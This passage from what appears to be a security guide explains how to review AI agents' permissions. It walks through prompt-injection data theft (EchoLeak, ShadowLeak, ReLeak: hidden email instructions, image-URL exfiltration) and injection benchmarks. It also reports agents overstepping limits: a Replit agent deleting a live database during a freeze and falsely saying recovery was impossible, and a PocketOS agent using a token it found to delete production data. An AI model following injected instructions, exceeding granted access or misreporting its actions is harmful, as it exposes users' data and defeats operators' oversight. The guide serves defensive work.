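A reviewer can draw the graph from configuration (permissions, connectors and the list of agents that may call each other) or from logs of what the agents did. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) distinguishes the two because a configuration describes the intended system, while a log describes one execution under particular conditions.

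Configuration shows what could happen, including attacks that nobody has tried. SpecterOps's product combines settings from several Microsoft services into one graph and draws an arrow only when it can confirm the relationship. According to Shamir, it did not yet cover messages between agents in Microsoft's Foundry platform or several kinds of shared connection. A reviewer therefore has to know whether a missing arrow means that the path does not exist or that the software cannot detect it.

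Logs show the actual order of events and can reveal undocumented connections, but they omit anything that has not happened yet. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of several clouds, which found that identities used only 1% of their permissions. Not all of those identities were agents, but a map of a similar company built from logs would omit the other 99% of permissions, which an attacker could still use.

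*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of map in a design called Agent-BOM. One layer lists the models, tools and stored memory that an agent could use. The other records the goals, decisions and actions of a particular run and links them to the tools and memory involved. To investigate an incident, an auditor finds a suspicious event, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, then checks whether the permissions and approvals along the path were valid. Li and colleagues reconstructed four staged attacks this way, including one in which poisoned memory carried over from an earlier session. These reconstructions show that the method can work, but not how often it would miss real attacks.

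Reviewers ranking risks before an incident should start with configuration, because they are looking for harm that has not yet occurred. They can then use logs to correct the map. If a connection appears in the logs but not on the map, the map is wrong. If a permission never appears in the logs, the company may be able to remove it, once somebody has checked that no rare task, such as year-end accounting, depends on it.

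### How a map goes wrong

Permissions change, and rereading them does not help with a task already running on the old ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that in long chains of delegation, a change or withdrawal of permission must interrupt the agents at work, and that checking only at the start of the task misses the change. If at noon the company removes B's right to call C, the reviewer needs to know what happens to a request that B sent at 11:59.

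Connectors change too, often without a new name. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the full public registry of MCP servers as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or network address, and 40.6% had made such a change while keeping the same identifiers. In 4.2% of cases, the server's address had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Many of these changes, such as a rewritten description, may be harmless. But the registry does not record what each server's tools do, so it would not show if a tool gained the ability to delete files.

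*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that rechecking only the connectors that have changed before misses too many of the descriptions that need another look. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content the reviewer saw and periodically rechecking all connectors.

Drawing a connector as a single node can hide an attack path between its tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but rejects dangerous ones, such as delete. An attacker uses the first tool to write the forbidden command into a file and the second to run the file. No code links the two tools, because the model or user chooses their order at run time. Zha and colleagues scanned 10,121 servers and found 27,123 possible flaws, of which 8,422 involved such chains.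 They tested 20 of the reported chains by hand and confirmed 19. The last tool did not cause the harm by itself in any of the 19. A reviewer should therefore give each tool its own node, at least in any connector that can write files or run commands.

Agents that create other agents add nodes after the map is finished. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in several permission modes. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside its assigned folder exactly when its parent could. Any agent that can create others therefore needs an arrow on the map to a node marked "new agent", with all of the parent's permissions. The paper also found that Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running. The new node should therefore keep its permissions on the map until someone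 has confirmed that the process has ended and its credentials no longer work.

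## Checking agents that read sensitive data

The shortest path in the example company runs from a stranger's email, through agent A, to an outside address that receives the payroll file. This path changes nothing in the company's systems, so a reviewer who ranks connections by what they can alter might rank A's connections near the bottom.

That would be a mistake, because nobody can undo a disclosure. If C deletes the customer table, the company can restore it from a backup. If B refunds the wrong order, the company loses at most $200 and may get it back. Once a stranger has the payroll file, the company can't delete the stranger's copy. It also can't change its employees' past salaries or home addresses the way it could change a leaked password.

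### Three conditions for a leak

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", published the best-known test for this danger in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can communicate externally. The attacker only has to supply some text, since the agent already has the data and a way to send it. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid combining all three conditions.

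The third condition is the easiest to miss. Sending mail obviously meets it, but Willison also counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link, because a web address can contain data. If an agent's answer includes an image stored at an attacker's address, and the address ends in a password, loading the image sends the password to the attacker's server. An agent with no "send" function may still leak data this way. A single connector can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that could read public bug reports, read private code and publish proposed changes.

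The test is sometimes too strict, because its result doesn't depend on how much an agent could leak or to whom. Agent B reads tickets, opens customer records and replies to customers, so it meets all three conditions. If the database let B open only the signed-in customer's record, B would still meet them, even though the worst leak would show a customer her own details.

A test that passes any agent that can't send data outside is too loose for harm other than theft. For example, it passes an agent that reads tickets and deletes records. If "outside" means outside the company, it also passes an agent that a curious employee could get to send him the payroll file. A reviewer should therefore count as an exit any destination where someone could see data they have no right to see.

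### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test and widens two of its conditions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state (anything a system stores, such as a booking) or communicates externally.

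An agent that needs all three in one session must not run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the company needs another reliable way to validate them.

Meta gives the example of a mail assistant much like A. The company could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. It might browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. That loss has to be permanent because text from the web is still in the prompt.

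The wider wording covers agents that destroy data as well as those that leak it. C reads text that customers typed, has administrator access and changes records, so the Rule of Two would require supervision even if C could not send messages.

The drawback is that trivial changes count as much as serious ones. Marking a ticket as read and paying an invoice are both changes of state. Applied literally, the rule would require a person to approve every $5 refund that B makes. Meta concedes that the rule is a poor fit for some uses people want, such as background jobs where waiting for approval is disruptive.

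In other respects the rule is too loose. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta's diagram labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". But an agent that reads only trusted mail can still send the wrong file, and an attacker may have taken over a trusted sender's account. An agent that reads outside mail and private files but can't send anything may still mislead its user with a false summary. Meta is more careful in its text, where it calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and warns that users may approve requests blindly.

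The phrase "within a session" also needs careful interpretation, because starting a new session breaks the path only if the agent carries nothing over. The poisoned memories that Xu and colleagues describe can carry over from one session to the next.

### EchoLeak: an email that could make an assistant leak files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's own material for relevant documents and adding them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2025 the company Aim Security reported an attack it named EchoLeak, which an outsider could use to steal that material.

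Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, reports that Copilot could read an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history. Only employees could ask Copilot questions, but its searches included their mailboxes, and anyone could send them an email.

The attack began with such an email, which the employee did not have to open. Aim's researchers made it long and covered many common workplace subjects so that Copilot's search would be more likely to pick it up. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the search picked up the email together with internal documents, and the model followed the instructions in the email. It put the most sensitive information it could find into the web address of an image and included that image in its answer. The employee's browser then tried to load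 the image, which sent the information to the attacker.

Four safeguards should have prevented this.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Stop emails that contain instructions for an AI | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Link filter | Remove outside links and images from answers | It did not recognise a less common way of writing them |
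| Browser rule on image sources | Load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request |
| Source references | Show which documents an answer drew on | The email asked its reader not to mention it |

The third failure is the most instructive because the browser rule was enforced outside the model. The browser contacted only an approved site, as the rule required, but that site then passed the request on.

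Copilot's access permissions worked, since it read only what the employee was entitled to read. But it acted as a confused deputy by reading that data for someone who had no right to any of it.

According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips the links and images in question from incoming outside content and has reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

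EchoLeak has no known victims. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that the product was in commercial use. The only known attacks were the researchers' own demonstrations. Microsoft told Aim that no customers were affected, and Microsoft was in the best position to know because its service relayed the data.

Customers may be unable to check such a statement themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related attack, ShadowLeak, on a ChatGPT research agent connected to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent collect data from the inbox and visit an attacker's address. The visit came from the provider's servers, so the customer's browser and device logs might contain no trace of it. The researchers who found ShadowLeak reported that it succeeded every time in repeated controlled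 tests.

### The same pattern a year later

Copilot had leaked data in a similar way before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which an email made Copilot gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link.

It has also happened since. In December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot that needed no click. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel. All three start with an email that the victim never opens, and differ in how the data leaves. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the three exits:

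- Copilot put data into an image address, and Microsoft's Bing service fetched the image.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link loaded with data, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to an outside server, from a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access.

Microsoft's injection filters stopped none of the three ReLeak attacks. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft fixed the last of them on 15 November, nearly three months after the final report. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the same patch dates. Cato sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft's patches confirm that the flaws were real. As with EchoLeak, Cato knows of no victims.

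In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed a Copilot attack that began with a click on a link. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary link checkers were unlikely to flag it.

Each time, Microsoft blocked the specific route through which data could leak, which is how vendors usually respond, according to Willison. This works until the assistant gains another ability that can leak data. Writing files and running code were useful additions to Copilot, but data could leak through both.

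Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. The emails show that attackers are trying this, but they don't confirm that any data was stolen.

### What each control leaves open

**Limiting retrieval to the requesting user's permissions** means that if a junior employee asks A about salaries, A finds only what she could open herself. This control is essential because without it any employee could read the payroll file by asking A. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, where the victim was entitled to everything that leaked. An attacker who reaches an employee's assistant gains more when that employee can open more, so A is riskier in an executive's mailbox than in a trainee's. The control also covers only what passes through the search.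 *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) notes that it does not protect secrets written into an agent's standing instructions, and that logs, memories and tool outputs each need their own protection.

**Separating outside content from private data.** The weak version of this control only marks outside text as data, and the model may still follow instructions in it. The strong version keeps outside text and private data out of the same prompt, so an agent answering a question about an internal project never receives mail from unknown senders. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" under such a rule, but their table of defences marks the rule as failing against the final leak, and they ran no experiments that could show which is correct.

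Strong separation should work wherever the company can maintain it. But people want assistants to combine outside and internal material, such as by answering a supplier's email using an internal price list. Outside text also gets into internal documents. When an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a shared file, the file still looks internal, and a filter based on the sender's address will let it through.

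**Restricting destinations** is the most dependable of the four, because it works even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions. But EchoLeak and ReLeak show that data can still leak through approved sites, so a reviewer has to check whether each approved service will fetch, forward or publish something on request. Even if A may write only to colleagues, one of them may automatically forward mail to a private account, or a group address may include a contractor. Company firewalls don't help when the agent runs on the provider's servers, as in ShadowLeak. Restricting destinations also doesn't stop leaks between colleagues.

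An **injection filter** examines incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Ravia explains that good training data for these filters is scarce because an injection can take almost any subject, tone or language. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, since 95% is a failing grade in web security. An attacker who fails can easily send another email. A filter is still worth having because it blocks crude attacks, but a reviewer should not delete an arrow from the map just because a filter is in place.

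### How often injections succeed

We can't tell from the published bypasses how often filters fail. All three ReLeak attacks got past Microsoft's filters, but the researchers kept looking until they found attacks that worked, and nobody counted the failed attempts.

Measurements of the models themselves are better. The security company PromptArmor tested 22 models on workplace tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, into which it had inserted attacks modelled on real ones. Its *FrontierBreach* reports how often the attacks achieved their goal, with five attempts at each test case. The percentages are consistent with 42 cases, or 210 attempts, per model. The table shows a selection of the results.

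| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The choice of model matters. Resistance improved a great deal from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7. It got worse from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a company that upgrades its model can't assume the new one is safer. The margins of error are too wide to rank the best four models with confidence.

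Even the low rates are high for a mailbox that anyone can write to. If each email independently had a 10% chance of success, an attacker who sent ten would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording may resist similar ones, but attackers can also learn from their failures.

These percentages are most useful for choosing between models. They don't measure the probability that A will leak the payroll file, because the attacks had various goals, including ransomware and tampering with systems, and a company's own controls would stop some of them. PromptArmor also sells AI security and advertises its benchmark as unusually hard on leading models. For the review itself, it is safest to assume that some injection will eventually succeed.

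### Questions for the reviewer, applied to agent A

A reviewer can settle most questions about a connection that lets an agent read sensitive data by using an outside email account, a web address that the company controls, and a harmless test file containing a unique phrase. The evidence should come from the running system, not design documents.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Agent A |
|---|---|---|
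| Who can write text that the agent will read? | Send a message from the outside account, ask the agent a related question, and check whether the message entered the prompt | Anyone who can email a member of staff, and anyone who can edit a shared file |
| What can it read for one request? | Ask for the test file as an employee who may not open it; read the credential's scope in the system that issued it | Staff mail and shared files, including payroll; the test must show whether A checks who is asking |
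| Does outside text share a prompt with private data? | The recorded prompt from the first test | Yes, since one search covers both |
| How can data leave? | A list of every tool, plus attempts to send the test phrase by mail, link, image and saved file | Mail to any address; links and images need testing |
| Which enforced control would stop it? | The same attempts with the injection filter off, and the record of what blocked them | None |
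| Would anyone find out, and when? | The log entries from the test, traced back to the outside message | The mail log may show the message, but only after it has gone |

The fifth test matters most. If the test phrase leaves the company when someone turns the filter off, the filter was the only protection.

A meets all of Willison's conditions and has all three of Meta's properties. The least disruptive fix is probably to let A write freely to colleagues but only draft messages to everyone else, which a person would then send. The company should also stop the program that displays A's answers from loading outside images or links, or data may still leak the way it did in EchoLeak. A could still send the payroll file to a colleague, so its searches must return only what the person asking is allowed to read. Even then, an outsider's email could make A send anything the person asking may read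 to another member of staff. Removing A's access to the payroll folder would protect that file from all of these routes, and A probably doesn't need the folder to help with mail.

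## Checking agents that act through privileged APIs

At worst, Agent A discloses information and Agent C deletes data. The company can undo a deletion only if it has a backup that C's credential can't reach. C uses a privileged API, one whose calls can change or destroy something important. B also uses one to issue refunds, and D uses one to approve payments. For each of these connections, a reviewer must find out whose authority the agent uses, because that determines who can cause harm and whether the log will identify them.

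### Whose authority the agent uses

Suppose a warehouse employee may correct delivery addresses in the shop's database but may not delete customers. She asks C to delete a customer record that she thinks is a duplicate. Whether C can delete it depends on how C signs in.

If C uses her authority, the company's sign-in service issues a token that names her as the requester and C as the program acting for her. C sends the token with the deletion request. The database checks her rights, refuses the request because she is not allowed to delete customers, and logs that she requested a deletion through C. This is called on-behalf-of access. If she lent C her password instead, the log would not show that C was involved.

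C could instead have its own account, usually called a service account. The database then checks C's permissions and receives no information about the employee. If the account can delete customers, the database deletes the record regardless of who asked. The log names C, so an investigator also needs C's own records to find out who made the request. Goel describes a company-wide assistant of this kind that let developers get source code they had no permission to open. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a scenario in which an attacker changes contracts and approves payments through a trusted procurement agent. The log entries look legitimate because they carry the agent's name, which delays detection.

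C currently signs in with a shared administrator credential. The deletion succeeds, and so would a request to empty every table or create a new administrator account. The log identifies the requester only as "administrator".

| Arrangement | Who can cause what | What the database's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Requester's authority | Each person can cause only what she could do herself | The requester, and C if the token names it |
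| C's own service account | Anyone who can get a request to C can cause whatever its account permits | C, but not who asked |
| Shared administrator credential | Anyone who can get a request to C can cause anything in the database | "Administrator" |

Using the requester's authority is the safest choice for staff requests, but it has limits. When a database engineer asks C for something, C has the engineer's rights for that task, and an instruction hidden in a customer's record could misuse them. EchoLeak misused its victim's rights in this way, and Copilot leaked only what the victim was entitled to read. Using the requester's authority also works only if the requester has rights in the database. A scheduled job has no requester, and a customer whose ticket reaches C through B has no database account.

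A service account suits that kind of work if its permissions are narrow. For example, an account that can change only delivery addresses limits C to that change, no matter who makes the request. C therefore probably needs staff authority for staff requests and a narrow service account for everything else. It doesn't need the shared credential to correct shop records.

### When an agent becomes a confused deputy

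Siu and colleagues give a formal condition for the confused deputy. They write each permission as a pair, made up of someone who may use a resource and the resource itself, and call the set of all permitted pairs R. An agent is a confused deputy when it uses a resource to carry out a user's request and

(user, resource) ∉ R, while (agent, resource) ∈ R.

The symbol ∈ means "is in" and ∉ means "is not in". In words, the user has no right to the resource, but the agent does, and the agent acts for the user.

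In their example, an employee signs in and asks an agent to "show me all employee salaries". The employee isn't allowed to open the HR database, so the pair (employee, HR database) is not in R. The agent does administrative work in that database, so (agent, HR database) is in R. If the agent runs the query and displays the result, it meets the condition. Every credential involved is valid, and the employee can get the salaries with a plain question, without tricking the agent.

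If the agent had only the employee's authority, the database would have refused the query. An agent with an administrator credential has full access to the database, so it can become a confused deputy for anyone with less access.

B is a harder case. It has the right to issue refunds and does so for customers, who don't have that right. Read literally, the condition covers every refund B makes, even the legitimate ones. But the company wants customers to be able to trigger a refund if they have returned the goods. A list of who may use which system can't express that right, because it depends on the order, the amount and the returns record. The condition is therefore good for finding connections that need a closer look, but the reviewer still has to ask what the company meant to allow.

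The Australian Signals Directorate describes a clearer violation, also hypothetical. A company lets an agent install software patches and gives it broad write access to files on company devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch everywhere and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, using its own permissions to delete logs that the insider has no right to delete.

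Installing the patch is the agent's normal work, so a reviewer who checked only the stated purpose would miss the request to delete logs. Deleting them also destroys evidence that investigators might need to find out what the insider did next. The Directorate recommends isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Isolation is more dependable because it doesn't rely on anyone recognising that "clean up" means deleting logs.

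### Permission to use a tool does not cover every call

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a package of ready-made code that connects the model to its tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether three frameworks check what an agent does with its tools. It distinguishes capability gating, which decides which tools an agent has, from per-call authorisation, which decides whether a given user may cause a particular action with particular values. For example, capability gating gives B a refund tool, and per-call authorisation decides whether B may use it to send $180 to a specific card for a specific order.

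Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit looked for a fixed rule that checks the values in a proposed call before it takes effect and refuses the call if they fail. All three limited which tools an agent could use, but none had such a rule by default.

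LangChain finds the tool the model named, typically checks that the values have the right format, and runs the tool, so an attacker's account number passes if it has the right format. A company can restrict both the actions available in Stripe's toolkit and its Stripe keys, but within those limits the toolkit passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Developers who want human approval in LangChain or LlamaIndex have to add it themselves.

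To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain carried out the change in a mock payment system. The study then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, which has five stages:

1. Refuse any tool that the company's policy does not list.
2. Refuse any restricted value, such as a payout account, that is not on an approved list.
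3. Refuse any payment whose amount is not an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Refuse any call that needs an idempotency key and lacks one. This is a unique reference that prevents the same payment from going through twice.
5. Allow the call only if it has passed every stage, and treat any error as a refusal.

ScopeGate blocked the change because the attacker's account was not on the approved list. The model must never supply that list, since an injection that can change the call could also change the list.

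ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared bypass attempts. The same set had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted the value "not a number" as an amount because a simple comparison with the ceiling didn't catch it. In a second test, an attacking model had 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to show how often it would interrupt real work.

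A companion test measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised call when the attack presented it as a necessary step in the task. On average, cheaper models attempted the call 60.3% of the time and flagship models 18.9%. Newer models have since replaced several of the tested models, but the difference still matters for an agent like B, because companies have a reason to use cheap models for large volumes of tickets.

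The study has one author and used mock payments. It did not inspect the server that Stripe hosts, which may have its own checks. But the main finding is about default settings in public code, so anyone can verify it. If an agent uses one of these frameworks, a reviewer should assume that nothing checks individual calls until someone shows otherwise.

ScopeGate would leave two of the example company's gaps open. It limits each payment but keeps no running total, so fifty $200 refunds would pass if each had its own key. Its published procedure also doesn't look up which user is making the request, so a company would have to load a different policy for each user to stop the salary query.

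A check of only the tool, vendor and amount would miss the mistake made by OpenAI's invoice agent, which renews a software subscription that nobody asked it to renew. The agent is allowed to use the payment tool, the vendor is on the approved list, and the amount is below the ceiling. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval for any new commitment. A payment service could do this by requiring the number of an approved invoice with every payment. Routine invoices would still go through, but a person would have to approve the renewal.

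### Two production databases deleted by mistake

Both of the best-documented cases of agents destroying production data were errors, with no attacker involved.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs software from plain-language requests. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any changes to production systems.

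Replit gave the app a single database for both development and real use, which Lemkin had not realised, so the agent had direct access to the live data. When its queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. The freeze was a set of instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and SaaStr writes that Replit offered no way to enforce it. The missing control was a separate development database, or at least a rule in the live one that rejected changes during the freeze.

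SaaStr recovered the data, even though the agent had said this was impossible. A company should therefore rely on the backup system for information about backups, not on the agent that caused the damage. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". Replit then separated development databases from production ones and made data easier to restore.

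The second case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what happened. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it worked for everything in the account. The agent used it to delete the production volume with a single call, which took nine seconds.

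PocketOS had instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. Railway's API did not require confirmation for deletions and, unlike Railway's dashboard, had no way to undo them. The backups appeared to be gone too, so PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. That Saturday, people were arriving to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping the customers reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

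Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. The recovery came too late to help PocketOS's customers that Saturday, so a reviewer should ask whether data can be restored and how long that takes. Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that volumes deleted through the API can now be recovered for 48 hours, which protects a company that notices the loss in that time.

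Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment such as staging, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Those limits control where a token works, so a token for managing domains in production might still have been able to delete a volume there unless it was also limited to certain operations.

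Crane also published the agent's written explanation, in which the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This fits the facts, but the model wrote it after the event, and it may not describe what led to the deletion. The API call, the token's scope and the missing confirmation are much firmer evidence.

Newer models have continued to make similar errors. A Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and how backups restored only part of the data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker.

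### What the controls would have stopped, and what they cost

Three controls address most of these failures. The table applies them to the examples.

| Harm | Per-call authorisation at the resource | Short-lived, task-scoped token | Limit on amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary query | Stops it, if the check uses the employee's rights | Stops it, if the token carries only those rights | Could cap the number of records returned |
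| Deleted firewall logs | Stops it | Stops it, if the token covers only patching | Little effect |
| Subscription renewal | Stops it, if every payment needs an approved invoice | Stops it, if the token names the invoice | No effect below the limit |
| Fifty wrongful $200 refunds | Stops them, if the check uses the returns record | No effect, since refunds are B's task | Caps the total |
| Replit deletion | Could reject it during the freeze | Stops it, if the live data has its own database | Could cap the number of records deleted |
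| PocketOS deletion | Could hold it for approval | Stops it | No effect, since one call deleted everything |

With per-call authorisation at the resource, the system that carries out the agent's calls checks who asked, which agent is acting, and what values the call contains before executing each one. A checker that covered only the agent's official payment or database tools would have missed the command that PocketOS's agent sent straight to Railway's API. Mellafe Zuvic similarly notes that ScopeGate protects a system only if every call that can change something passes through it.

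The main drawback is the work of writing the rules and keeping them up to date. Goel warns that a mistake in a policy can block legitimate work or create a new weakness. Some rules also depend on data from other systems. For example, the payment service can't check whether a customer returned the goods unless somebody connects it to the returns record. Sending too many decisions to people can also lead them to approve requests blindly, which Meta warns about.

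Giving the token either a short lifetime or a scope limited to its task could have prevented the PocketOS deletion. A token that expired after the domain change would have been useless by the time the agent found it, and a token that covered only domains could not have deleted a volume. Expiry helps much less when the agent's current token is too broad, because a nine-second deletion fits within any useful lifetime. It does help against token theft, including theft from a supplier that stores the company's tokens.

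These tokens require a service that issues and exchanges them, and a narrow scope can interrupt a task that turns out to need more access. OpenAI recommends pausing such a task to request approval instead of quietly widening the token's scope. It also warns that stopping an agent may not cancel tokens the agent already has, and that revoking a token doesn't stop work already under way. Incident responders therefore have to stop the agent and revoke its tokens.

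Limits on amounts, including daily totals, are the simplest of the three controls. If the payment service allowed B $1,000 of refunds a day, a run of wrongful $200 refunds would end after five. A database can similarly limit how many records one task may delete. But a limit applies equally to wrongful and legitimate refunds. A fraudster could take $1,000 every day until someone noticed, and honest customers would have to wait for refunds once the day's limit was reached.

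Controls that make legitimate work difficult may also push staff towards tools that the company supervises less, according to OpenAI. The strictest checks therefore belong on actions that are costly or hard to reverse. B could refund small amounts automatically when the returns record matches, while C would need an engineer's approval to delete a table.

### Whether the risk is new

All of these controls predate language models, so it is unclear whether agents pose a new risk or just expose old mistakes in granting permissions.

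In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, was down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. Engineers had reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the working environment. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says that such incidents can happen with any developer tool, "AI-powered or not". It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

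The Decoder cites an AWS employee who told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that AWS had a second outage. The two explanations for the December outage are compatible, since an agent could have both chosen the wrong action and had permissions that allowed it.

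Others share Amazon's view. Goel concludes that many agent risks come from tools with too many privileges and credentials inherited from their environment, rather than from new kinds of vulnerability. SiliconANGLE's *Weak API controls are one of the biggest threats* (2026), written by the head of security at the API company Postman, argues that companies need to implement proven principles properly, not invent new ones. The PocketOS case supports this view, because any program with that token could have deleted the volume.

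A script that manages domains makes only the calls its programmer wrote, so its token's other permissions can go unused for years. PocketOS's agent went looking for a credential and used it for something nobody had planned. Abdelwahab argues that an agent's actions are less closely tied to what it was asked to do than a human user's, and that agents tend to continue after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. In Goel's experiment, the agent ran system commands in four of ten runs, even though nobody was attacking it and the task required only reading and writing files. This was a small test of one model.

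An agent's speed makes such errors harder to contain. An engineer can also delete the wrong database, but an agent can go from a failed login to a deleted volume before anyone reads an alert. Monitoring is therefore useful mainly for starting the recovery when an action takes nine seconds.

The objection is right about the remedy, but it doesn't justify leaving old permissions unchanged. A company might reasonably have tolerated excess permissions on a script that never used them. Once an agent can reach the same credential, the reviewer has to assume it may use any of those permissions. The known incidents don't show that agents destroy data more often than engineers do, because nobody has counted how many tasks each has completed safely.

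For C, the company has to replace the administrator password and also search C's server for other credentials, because PocketOS's agent did its damage with a token that nobody had given it.

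## Checking messages between agents

Replacing C's administrator password would stop other programs from borrowing C's access, but customers could still reach C through B. Suppose a customer writes to B, "Please change the delivery address on order 5120 to 14 Mill Lane," but the order belongs to someone else. B passes the request on and C updates the database, each using its own access to do its usual job, and the goods go to a thief.

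### Four questions about every message

Before C acts, the system around it has to settle four questions:

1. Who sent the message?
2. Did anyone alter it on the way?
3. Did the sender have authority to ask for this?
4. Did any of the content come from a low-trust source?

Encryption and signatures let the receiver check who sent a message and whether it was changed. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends mutual TLS between agents, in which each program proves its identity with a certificate and the connection is encrypted. B can also sign each message with a secret key. If the signature is valid, the message came from a holder of B's key and nobody has changed it since. An attacker could still record a genuine message and send it again, so the signed part should include the time and a number that C's system accepts only once.

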